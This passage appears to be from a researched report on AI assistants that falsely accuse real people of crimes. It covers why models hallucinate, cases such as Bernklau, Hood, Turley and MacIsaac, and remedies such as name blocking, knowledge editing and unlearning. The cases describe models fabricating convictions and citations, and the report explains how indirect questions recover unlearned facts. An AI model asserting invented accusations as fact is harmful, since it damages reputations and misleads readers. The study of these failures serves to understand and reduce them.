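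The proof also assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so that no other fact gives a clue to it. It assumes that there is only one way to write that answer, that the training text contains no errors, and that users ask about each person as often as the training text does. If users asked about private individuals more often than that, the error rate would probably be higher.

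Post-training can remove the link entirely. Pretraining tends to make a model well calibrated. But an assistant that learns to decline when unsure no longer matches the training text, so under the formula it can make fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable.

The theorem explains why a model gets Vasskamp's birthday wrong, but not why it would falsely call her a criminal. Whether she has a fraud conviction is a yes-or-no question, so in the formula *E* is 1, the second term is 2, and the guaranteed minimum is below zero. Convictions also follow a pattern. Most people have none, so a model that always answered "no" would usually be right.

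Mathematicians have also questioned how widely the 2023 proof applies. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of the bound no longer guarantees any errors when the training set is large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala had avoided this problem with a further assumption about how probable the unseen statements are. *Innovation* distinguishes between showing that a calibrated model must make some errors and showing how many, and it derives new lower bounds. This criticism does not directly apply to the newer formula, in which the correction for the size of the training set shrinks as the set grows.

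Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that follow-up experimental work largely confirms the relationship between errors, singletons and calibration. They acknowledge that paper titles are an awkward case, because models often invent them even though a title usually appears in several places as authors publicise their work. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

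### Why models keep guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue, partly from a review of ten influential evaluations, that common tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave very little.

According to OpenAI, its small model o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong, while another small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher by right answers, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

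Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens when a developer tries to reduce errors. They had four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer if their two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. Both rates also fell for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the number of right answers would reject the change for all four models.

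Their remedy is to tell the model how much an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is greater than:

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 60%, a guess would lose 0.6 points on average. When the researchers stated a penalty of 1 point, the safer method of comparing two answers now raised GPT-5's average score, from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the comparison, so they would have done better by declining every question.

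The experiment shows that common tests would penalise a more cautious model, but not how much this influences developers. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, so the incentive can't be overwhelming.

A single penalty would also be too crude for statements about people. A model that is 80% sure of Vasskamp's birthday might reasonably state it, but the same confidence would not justify saying that she stole from a charity. Kalai and colleagues accept that how serious an error is depends on context, and that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model would therefore have to apply a higher threshold to accusations without being told to.

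### Fame, language and shared names

Models tend to make more errors about people who rarely appear in training text. Min and colleagues grouped people by how often they appeared in a large collection of training text. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. Perplexity's score fell by half, even though it could search the web and everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page. Both systems are from 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern fits the theory about facts that rarely appear in training text.

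Biographies also became less accurate as they went on. Min and colleagues suggest that models begin with common facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. A test of short questions would miss this decline. It may matter most for people like Vasskamp, because a model can produce few accurate statements about them before it starts to guess.

There is less evidence on how error rates vary by language. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models with Arabic questions designed to provoke errors. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual errors at 25%, followed by Claude Opus at 33%, while o3 and two models built for Arabic, Jais and Noon, exceeded 80%. The questions were not specifically about people. The figures also don't show that Arabic speakers get worse answers than English speakers, which would require testing the same questions in both languages. Questions with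 a false premise caused errors in every model, which suggests that models may repeat a false rumour about a person when a question assumes it is true.

Averages like those for PersonQA can't show whether models make more errors about women than men, or about Nigerians than Americans. Raw error rates for each group could reveal a gap but wouldn't explain it. The lists of public figures in the experiments on tone contained too many men and Westerners, and if training text has the same imbalance, a gap could reflect how much text there is about each group. To rule out that explanation, researchers would need to compare people who appear about equally often in training text.

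Shared names create a different risk, because a false claim about one person may be true of another. Wang and Song's test showed that GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave a person in a text the occupation of a celebrity with the same full name. Shared names could also mislead an automatic fact-checker. If another Dorrit Vasskamp had a fraud conviction, a checker that searched for the name might find a report of it and mark the accusation against the councillor as true. The measured error rate would then be too low for people harmed by shared names.

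### Damaging falsehoods and negative skew

None of the error rates above measures damaging falsehoods separately. OpenAI's category of major errors comes closest, but it can include errors that harm no one's reputation, such as a wrong dose of medicine.

Estimating how many people a model defames requires both its error rate and the missing number, which is the share of false claims that are serious accusations. Suppose an assistant writes a million biographies, each with 35 claims, and 1% of the claims are false. That makes 350,000 false claims. If one in ten thousand of these is a serious accusation, the assistant has defamed about 35 people, but if one in a hundred is, it has defamed about 3,500. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a developer could halve the total number of errors without reducing the number of false accusations.

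None of this work tests whether a negative skew towards someone makes damaging fabrications about them more likely, either. Such a link is plausible, because a model that lacks a fact may fill the gap with something it associates with the name, such as a scandal.

The politicians with the most negative scores in the name-swap tests, such as Donald Trump and Marine Le Pen, are also very famous, and models have plenty of accurate information about famous people. A simple comparison might therefore find fewer fabrications about these politicians, even if a negative skew makes fabrications more likely. To separate the effect of skew from that of fame, researchers would need to choose people with similar amounts of coverage but different skew scores, generate many biographies of each, and count the false accusations. They would also need to check court records, because some accusations might be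 true.

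## Cases reported from products in use, and the harm they did

Falsehoods that damage reputations usually become public one at a time, when people discover that an assistant has called them criminals and tell a reporter or a court. Only the companies have the logs that could show what caused each error, so the explanations below are inferred from the assistants' output.

### A court reporter and a whistleblower cast as offenders

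Martin Bernklau reported on trials in the German city of Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and city into Microsoft's Copilot to see how his articles came across online. The reply described him as a 54-year-old child abuser who had confessed and felt remorse. It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a drug dealer and a con man who preyed on widows. "They were all court cases I wrote about," he told Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. Copilot also provided his real address and phone number, with directions to his home.

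Bernklau filed a criminal complaint. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to act because no real person had written the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. A Bavarian data protection office then contacted Microsoft, as heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports, and the claims disappeared. They came back after three days, according to a German television report that the video company alugha published as a translated transcript. Microsoft pointed to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers, and Bernklau hired a lawyer.

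In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, attributes the error to the training text. Bernklau's name appeared for years on stories about abuse, violence and fraud, so the model would have learned to link it with the words used for those crimes. Bernklau was connected with the trials, but the model got his role in them wrong.

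Thorne did not test this explanation. Copilot also uses results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so it may instead have found Bernklau's articles and mistaken their author for the defendant. As with Grok's praise of Musk, only the company could have switched off search to test which explanation was right.

A case from Sydney suggests that an AI system can falsely accuse someone just by misreading a page. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a graphic designer who illustrated a 2025 newspaper story about a three-year-old girl who vanished in 1970. The story named an alleged murderer and credited the designer for the picture. Google's AI summary then named the designer as the alleged murderer, an error Google quickly corrected. A single credit in a recent article could hardly have created a strong stored association, so the system probably misread the text it had retrieved.

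Brian Hood's case fits Thorne's explanation better. Hood helped to expose an international bribery scandal linked to Australia's central bank, and the Victorian Supreme Court commended his courage, according to UTS's *Test case tanks*. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Sands (2023) reported in *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* that ChatGPT had generated the false claim that Hood pleaded guilty to bribery and went to prison. At the time, ChatGPT generally answered without searching the web. It had probably learned from news coverage to associate Hood's name with "bribery" and "guilty", but not that he had reported the crime.

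Hood announced that he would sue OpenAI unless it corrected the claims. The suit would have been the first for defamation over ChatGPT, but he dropped it. The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* quotes him saying "cost was a huge factor", since the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

Heise notes that the same confusion could affect lawyers, judges and anyone else whose work involves defendants. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered his children, had no such connection to a crime, so this explanation doesn't cover every false accusation.

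### People with similar names

Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 after a Bing search that used ChatGPT confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Bing's answer attributed the terrorist's guilty plea and eighteen-year sentence to the technologist. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration.

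The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes the error as a merger of two unrelated documents. Probably the search found pages about both men and the model combined them into one biography. Wang and Song found that near-misspellings of a celebrity's name rarely misled current models, but they gave each model a text about only one person, while a search can return pages about several.

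The case of Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, may be another merger. He says that Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown above the search results, listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and described him as being on the national sex offender registry. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) gives the period on the registry as 20 years.

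The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac because of the summary, and later apologised for relying on a search that had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you" (quoted by Stoddard (2026) in *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*). This wording is consistent with the model either merging his record with another man's or inventing the offences. The precise figure of 20 years doesn't show which happened, because models can invent precise details too.

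### An accusation with an invented source

In 2023 law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools. It produced five, with realistic details and citations. Three appeared to be false, according to a *Washington Post* article preserved in the AI Incident Database. In one of those three, a former student accused Jonathan Turley of Georgetown University of making suggestive comments and trying to touch her on a law school trip to Alaska. ChatGPT quoted a *Washington Post* story dated 21 March 2018 for this example.

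Almost every part of this was wrong, and the newspaper story didn't exist. Turley teaches at George Washington University, has never taken students on a trip, and has never faced a harassment complaint from a student, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*.

The request itself probably contributed, because a model asked to list several examples with sources will make up plausible ones when it lacks real ones. Some details of the accusation may have come from real coverage. The *Post* did mention Turley that month, in a story dated 25 March in which he discussed a former law student of his, the lawyer Michael Avenatti. The false accusation includes the same newspaper, the same month and a former student. This could be a coincidence, because newspapers often quote Turley, but it is what one would expect if the model had stored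 fragments of the coverage and combined them wrongly.

The fake citation made the accusation more convincing but also easier to disprove, because anyone could search the newspaper's archive for 21 March 2018. Bernklau had no such easy way to disprove his false biography, because the trials in it had really taken place.

### Summaries that overstate a real document

Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X, alleging that their AI products showed users statements that a federal court had found him responsible for deception or fraud. After he sold a crypto asset, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud and of failing to register the sale. A federal court ruled against him on registration but declined to decide the fraud claims without a trial because the facts were in dispute. He then settled without admitting or denying anything.

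The system probably made this error by attributing the SEC's allegations to the court. The SEC's press release describes its complaint as alleging "material misrepresentations" and "deceptive conduct", and later reports the court's ruling about registration. One of the disputed outputs uses both phrases but attributes them to court rulings.

The statement is also closer to the truth than the others in this section. The SEC did accuse Grybniak of fraud, and the settlement included a $100,000 penalty. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that newspapers often face libel suits over this sort of overstatement. This error may be the hardest for a reader to catch, because the link leads to a real document that contains the same words. James Keene complained of a cruder error of the same type, a life sentence that Wikipedia did not mention.

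### Lost work and confrontations

MacIsaac's case is the best evidence that someone lost work over a false AI statement, because the organisation that cancelled his concert confirmed the reason. The First Nation had booked him for 19 December 2025. According to his statement of claim, community members saw the AI Overview and complained, and the First Nation confronted him with the summary and cancelled the concert. It then apologised publicly and acknowledged that it had acted on incorrect information from an AI-assisted search.

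MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for 1.5 million Canadian dollars, divided equally between general, aggravated and punitive damages. The total doesn't measure his loss, because punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant. According to Search Engine Journal, he alleges that Google knew, or ought to have known, that the summaries could be untrue, and that it offered no apology or retraction.

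The consequences alleged in *Murray v. Alphabet* are much worse, but we have only the plaintiff's word for them. Murray, who lives in Utah, says Google's AI Overview invented sex crime allegations against him that appear nowhere else. The case reached federal court in May 2026, and Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* quotes the complaint at length. Murray alleges that he has received a stream of hostile messages and calls, that strangers in shops and petrol stations have questioned him about "charges", and that his partner's family confronted him. He says his house cleaners stopped coming after their mother heard the accusations, and that she admitted telling others in town he was a sex offender. He also alleges lost clients, cancelled contracts and a growing threat of bankruptcy.

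The plaintiff still has to prove these claims, and that will be difficult for some of them. Clients leave for many reasons and seldom say why, so the lost contracts are harder to check than the account of the cleaners, who could testify with their mother about why they stopped. If the complaint is accurate, it also shows how a falsehood can spread far beyond the people who saw it on a screen. Most people in town would have heard it from a neighbour or a relative, and a correction by Google would not reach them.

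Bernklau reported a different kind of harm, describing the answers as a violation of his dignity. They also put him at some physical risk, because Copilot told anyone who asked that a child abuser lived at his address and gave directions to it. He had to approach prosecutors, a data protection office and a lawyer. Hood's experience suggests that using a lawyer can be expensive.

### Whether readers believe the accusation

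According to Murray's complaint, many people refused to hear his explanation or didn't believe it, because they had seen what Google presented. But the First Nation accepted that it had been wrong. Neither case shows how readers typically react. People who doubted the summary about Murray had no reason to stop him in a shop, so he would have met mainly those who believed it.

An accusation can also do harm without anybody quite believing it. Suppose that a venue's organisers consider it ten times worse to host a sex offender than to cancel an innocent man's concert. They will do better on average by cancelling whenever they think the accusation is more than about 9% likely to be true:

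*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1, which gives *p* > 1/11

Here *p* is the probability that the accusation is true. The organisers would therefore have made the same decision even if a warning had cut their belief in the accusation against MacIsaac from 80% to 20%. They would have needed a reason to check the claim, for example by looking up a court record or phoning the musician.

General warnings also give readers no way to tell which statements are false. Jessica Heesen, an AI expert interviewed in the German broadcast, said that Copilot's terms of use described it as meant only for entertainment. Few people read the terms, and a reader who took that warning seriously would have to doubt MacIsaac's music awards as much as the false report of his convictions.

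An experiment could measure these effects separately. Researchers would show three groups the same false accusation, as an AI summary, a newspaper report or an anonymous post, and add a warning for a random half of each group. They would record who opened the source, how likely people thought the accusation was to be true, and whether they would still hire the accused person. They would then show everyone a denial and ask again. The test would also need some true accusations, because a warning that made people doubt everything equally would not help them tell which were false.

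### Who gets to answer

Turley was able to write about the accusation in *USA Today*, and the *Washington Post* investigated it. Hood's threat to sue made international news. Bernklau is much less famous, but as a journalist he knew how to get a story covered, and German television reported his.

Publicity can change what the assistants produce. When a writer for The Decoder asked Copilot about Bernklau after the broadcast, it drew on the news reports and described him as a man whom an AI system had falsely labelled a child abuser. Perplexity, also drawing on the reports, gave a similar answer. These answers are an improvement, but the first thing a stranger learns from them about Bernklau is still that he was once linked to child abuse.

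Fame can also increase the harm. MacIsaac's career had already produced plenty of salacious coverage, according to Unpublished, which may have made a new scandal easier to believe. More people also search for a famous fiddler than for a house painter, so a false summary about the fiddler reaches more people.

A private person's main problem is finding out that a chatbot has made false claims about them. Bernklau found out because he happened to search for himself. Hood learned of the claims about him from members of the public, according to ThePrint's *Australian mayor readies world's 1st defamation case against OpenAI over ChatGPT content*. The accusation against Turley surfaced because Volokh was checking the chatbot's answers, and the one against MacIsaac because the First Nation showed him the summary. A landlord might look up an applicant for a flat, read falsely that she has a conviction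 for fraud, and rent to someone else. He would have no reason to tell her why. If she searched for her own name later, she might get a harmless answer, since outputs vary between attempts. If she never learns of the accusation, she can't use the stronger legal position she has as a private figure.

### What collections of cases cannot show

The Volokh Conspiracy counted nine US defamation suits over AI output by June 2026, including those of Robby Starbuck, the radio host Mark Walters and the solar company Wolf River Electric. That number says very little about how many people assistants have defamed. It depends on three things:

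suits = people defamed × share who find out × share of those who sue

The number of lawsuits doesn't show how many people models have defamed. There would be 10 suits if models defamed 10,000 people, 5% found out and 2% of those sued, or if models defamed 500 people, half found out and 4% of those sued. Nobody knows how many people are defamed or what share of them find out, and Hood's decision shows that whether they sue depends partly on money. A rise in lawsuits could mean that models are making more errors, or only that more people have heard that they can sue.

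The known cases are also a biased sample. Journalists and lawyers are common among them, perhaps because their names appear near descriptions of crimes in the training text, or because they search for themselves and know what to do about a false result. False accusations of sex crimes or murder are more likely to make news than a false report of bankruptcy, and hardly anyone complains about a false statement in their favour.

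Public databases add other problems. The AI Incident Database's entry for Bernklau rests on three reports, and most coverage of his case goes back to a single German broadcast. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor and labels its summaries as AI-generated. The summary in *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* treats Starbuck's harm as established because a court let his case proceed, but such a ruling doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. Human writers make mistakes too. Thorne's article reports that Walters won his suit against OpenAI, but he lost.

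The reports also seldom include how many people saw an output. A screenshot shows only that it appeared once. Google could search its logs for the summaries that accused MacIsaac or Murray and count the users who received them. It could also search for every summary that linked a private person to a serious crime and check those claims against court records. That would give the first real estimate of how often its summaries falsely accuse private people of serious crimes.

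## Whether a false portrayal can be prevented or corrected

The bluntest way to stop a chatbot from repeating a false accusation is to stop it from mentioning the person at all. Other methods are to train the model to decline to answer, give it better text to work from, or change what it has stored. How well each method works depends partly on where the falsehood came from.

### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that typing it anywhere in a prompt led to an error message and ended the chat. Asking the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left did not make it produce the name either. Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

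The cause was a hard-coded filter, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The model is unchanged and writes its answer as usual, but separate software stops the reply if it contains a listed name. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, notes that the filter affected the ChatGPT apps but not OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use the same models. Hood's name was probably the first on the list. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agreed to add it after he threatened to sue over the false bribery claims. Willison calls this an out-of-court settlement, but Hood told The Courier that he dropped the case largely because of the cost.

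Blocking a name takes effect quickly, but it blocks true information as well as false. While Turley's name was blocked, users could not learn from ChatGPT that the harassment story about him was invented. The filter also affects everyone who shares the name. A teacher called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to edit his CV, and it was unclear which David Mayer OpenAI meant to block. OpenAI later unblocked that name but left the other five blocked. A filter that looks for exact names can also miss descriptions, such as "the man who was mayor of Hepburn Shire in 2023".

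Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* presents the blocks on certain names as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats. If a threat is enough to get a name blocked, a politician could use one to keep a real conviction out of ChatGPT's answers.

### Declining to answer and searching the web

Training a model to decline is more selective, because the model can still say what it knows. A developer can ask it many questions with known answers, find the ones it usually gets wrong, and reward it for saying "I don't know" to those. This helps, but even the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini got about a quarter of the SimpleQA questions wrong.

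The method is weakest when a model recognises a name but lacks the relevant fact, as with Andrej Karpathy's papers, or when the error is based on a real association, as the false claim about Hood probably was.

Web search can supply the missing fact. It should help most with people like Dorrit Vasskamp, about whom a model has little information but whose council has a website. It also makes some errors easier to correct. If a false page caused the wrong answer, the company can drop that page from its search results, and the next answer can change without retraining.

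But search can also cause errors when a page is wrong, when it is about someone else with the same name, or when the model misreads it. A second program could compare each sentence about a person with the cited page and delete any that the page does not support. That should catch a misreading like the one James Keene alleges, but not a false claim that the model copied accurately from the page.

### Editing a stored fact

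*Knowledge editing* tries to change one fact by altering a small part of a model's weights. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual procedure with the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit is meant to change this to "English". Researchers often insert false facts like this one because a model that gives the new answer must have got it from the edit.

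They first find the token and the layer that most strongly determine the answer. The token is often the last one in the name. At "Darrieux", a list of numbers *k* enters that layer, which multiplies it by a table of weights *W*. The researchers search for an output *m* that would make the model answer "English", then calculate a change Δ to the weights so that:

(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *m*

A second condition keeps the layer's output for a sample of unrelated text close to what it was before.

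*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains why early tests misleadingly made editing look almost perfect. In those tests, researchers fed the model the correct answer token by token. For one of the paper's questions, whom Grete Stern married, the model might only have had to produce "Coppola" after they had supplied "Horacio". They also cut off its output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any errors that followed.

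Six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of Llama 2 7B's errors when Yang and colleagues let the model answer freely, compared with the roughly 96% that earlier work had reported. They made each of those edits to a fresh copy of the model. When they made 1,000 edits to the same copy, the success rate fell to about 10%, which would be a serious problem for a company with thousands of complaints.

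Correcting an accusation is harder still, because the correction is often a denial. Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then had it complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". On one dataset, the model gave the denied answer 76% to 86% of the time, depending on which of nine editing methods they used. The edits had associated the name with the word, and the "not" had little effect. A company that edited a model with "Dorrit Vasskamp was not convicted of fraud" might therefore strengthen the association between her and fraud.

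Editing in a positive fact avoids this problem. For Hood, the company could edit in that he was the whistleblower in the bribery scandal. This wouldn't work for Turley, because the accusation against him has no true version to substitute.

Even after a successful edit, a model may not treat the new statement as true. Most of the methods Liu and colleagues tested made Qwen2.5 7B complete the original sentence as intended in more than 80% of cases. But when asked whether the new statements were true, the edited models answered correctly only 27% to 37% of the time on the same dataset. Old answers can also return after ordinary further training. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), such training changed every targeted answer in Llama 3 8B, but the old answer returned in 29% to 49% of cases when the prompt included text designed to revive it.

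Edits damage other facts too. If an edit moves LeBron James to a new team, facts that depend on his team should change, but his nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a small, old model. On average, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 65% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

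Editing a model can make it portray unrelated people falsely. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten edits to Llama 3 8B and used other AI models to look for differences in what it wrote. The edited model often described entertainers as political figures with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these false portrayals.

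### Unlearning a person

*Unlearning* aims to remove a whole subject from a model. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Jackie Chan. After unlearning, the model should produce no information about him, however the user words the question, and should answer other questions as before.

Researchers usually prepare one set of text about the person and another about subjects the model should keep. They then adjust the weights to minimise:

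*L* = *L*_forget + λ*L*_retain

The first term is high while the model still reproduces facts about the person. The second rises as the model's answers about other things get worse, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The simplest method lowers the probability of the text about the person, which can damage the model's other abilities.

In *LEAF-OPD*, Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026) train the model to refuse instead. They make two copies of it and instruct one, the teacher, to withhold information about the person. The other, the student, writes an answer without that instruction, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher gets no such instruction for questions about other subjects, so the student learns to answer those much as before.

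Researchers tested unlearning on Llama 3 8B with questions about celebrities, scoring how much of the correct answer the model reproduced. On subjects the model was supposed to forget, the score fell from 76.9 to 16.0 out of 100, though it was still 29.2 on questions designed to get around the unlearning. On closely related subjects it was supposed to remember, the score fell from 87.6 to 77.1. The model would therefore also give less accurate answers about people who had never complained. In a separate test on Qwen3 8B, leaving out the training on other subjects cut a measure of the model's general usefulness from 0.64 to 0.02.

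Making a model forget more people at once is harder. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), when the number of famous people to forget doubled from 10 to 20, the share of questions about them that the model still answered correctly rose from 6.1% to 16.9%.

A model can stop using a person's name but still retain information about that person. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to recover information about people whom Llama 3.1 8B had supposedly forgotten. They used nicknames, descriptions, clues about relationships, other languages and conversations over several turns. Their own unlearning method, ERUF, weakens the activity in the model that is specific to the person.

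| Unlearning method | Answers that still named the person | Rate of recovery by indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 63.9% |
| OPT-OUT | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| SimNPO | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| LUNAR | 56.1% | 70.2% |
| ReGLU | 1.5% | 72.1% |
| ERUF | 1.1% | 20.2% |

ReGLU almost eliminated the name, but indirect questions recovered slightly more information than they had from the original model. A company that checked only for the name would have considered ReGLU a success. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the four rival methods were not designed to resist such questions, and they do not claim that ERUF deletes the information permanently. ERUF also failed on a smaller Llama model, which stopped naming the people but became about three times as likely to begin its answers with words associated with them.

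Anyone who can train a model further has another way to bring the information back. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) removed information about ten famous people from each of three models, retrained the models on half of the passages used for the removal, and tested them with separate questions. They did the same for other kinds of content, such as hazardous biology. They found that most removal methods alter parts of the model's activity that also represent common words and broad topics, and that further training undoes the removal because it changes the same parts.

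Their own method largely avoids those parts. After retraining, it had lowered the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival method had. But removal was incomplete. With one of the better versions, Qwen3.5 9B still gave the correct answers about famous people an average probability of 23.8% per token.

A model may also be able to infer a missing fact from other facts, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues. For example, a model that has lost the name of Vasskamp's husband might still have the name of her sons' father.

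Unlearning is poorly suited to invented accusations. These tests measure the removal of true facts about celebrities, but the claim that Vasskamp stole from a charity may not come from any document or stored fact. If unlearning removed the facts about her but the model still recognized her name, the model might guess more often.

Pope and colleagues found a hint of this when they also studied a version of Llama 2 7B from which other researchers had tried to remove Harry Potter. On prompts about other subjects, it more often assigned people the wrong role or made up vague stories, though the effect was mild. Training the model to refuse, as Pang and colleagues did, should reduce the guessing, but it also withholds true information about the person, which is the main drawback of a name block.

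### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

A company can also withdraw the whole model. In autumn 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, after a complaint from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee.

According to TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, when asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma generated the claim that a state trooper had accused her of pressuring him to obtain prescription drugs during a 1987 campaign, and of non-consensual acts, with links to news articles that supposedly supported this. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive that none of it was true, and that even the year was wrong because she had run in 1998.

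The senator published the letter on Friday 31 October, and Google announced hours later that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that Google blamed misuse of a model meant for developers, and that Gemma remained available through the API.

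The withdrawal removed the easiest way to get the false answer but did not correct it. Gemma is an open model, so people who had already downloaded it could still get the same accusation. Google probably responded so quickly in large part because of who was complaining, and a councillor like Vasskamp could hardly expect the same response within hours.

In a statement on 3 November, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn accused Google of a long history of smearing conservatives. One invented answer cannot show a political skew. Showing one would require asking the model the same questions about comparable senators from both parties, changing only the name.

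### Developers' written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI told its assistant not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, but generally allowed it to share public information about public figures. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also commits OpenAI to letting users debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", which leaves room for satire.

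Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 treats privacy as one of several values for the model to weigh. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions but not performative ones, such as role-play the user requested. Claude would therefore break them by inventing a theft in a profile of Vasskamp, but not by writing a satirical monologue in her voice, though it should still consider whether the monologue could harm her. Anthropic's usage policy, which applies to users, has also prohibited deceptive information about a person. That would cover a fabricated quotation that someone passes off as real.

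Rules of this kind work best on requests that a model can recognise, such as a request for a home address. They are much less effective against fabrication, because a model that treats an invented criminal conviction as fact has no indication that the rule applies.

OpenAI released early results on how well its models follow the Spec alongside the February 2025 version, but an overall score cannot show how a model treats real people. Researchers could test this by asking a model for a senator's speech labelled as satire, the same speech labelled as a leaked transcript, and the senator's actual words on an obscure subject. A model that follows the Spec should write the first, decline the second, and say so if it has no real quotation for the third.

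### Responding to a complaint about one false statement

Suppose Vasskamp tells a company that its assistant accuses her of stealing from a charity. Her complaint may affect the company's legal position, because people there now know that she disputes the claim. They first need to reproduce it, and a few harmless answers prove little. If the accusation appears in one answer in a hundred, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

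1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Staff should make these attempts with search on and then off, wording the question several ways. If the accusation appears only with search on, they can remove the page responsible or turn off generated summaries for her name, and either change can take effect quickly. They should then repeat the test over several weeks, since Copilot's false claims about Martin Bernklau came back after three days.

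If the accusation comes from the model itself, a narrow filter is more realistic than editing or unlearning. The filter would block only answers that connect this Dorrit Vasskamp with theft, so users could still read about her votes on the ring road. A second model would have to classify each answer by its meaning, and it would make mistakes. It might block a news report about the false accusation, or miss the accusation when it is reworded.

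The company could also add a short, fact-checked profile of Vasskamp to the model's input whenever a user asks about her. The profile should describe her career and leave out the accusation, because even a denial can keep her name linked to it, as happened to Bernklau.

Staff should rerun the same 300 questions on every new model before release, including through the API. If none of the 300 answers repeats the accusation, the model probably repeats it less than 1% of the time, which could still mean dozens of false answers if thousands of people ask about Vasskamp. The company should give her the counts from before and after the fix.

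## Defamation claims in United States courts

A company that ignores a complaint like Dorrit Vasskamp's may find a later lawsuit harder to defend. But judges have so far ruled on only a handful of suits over AI output, most of them at an early stage.

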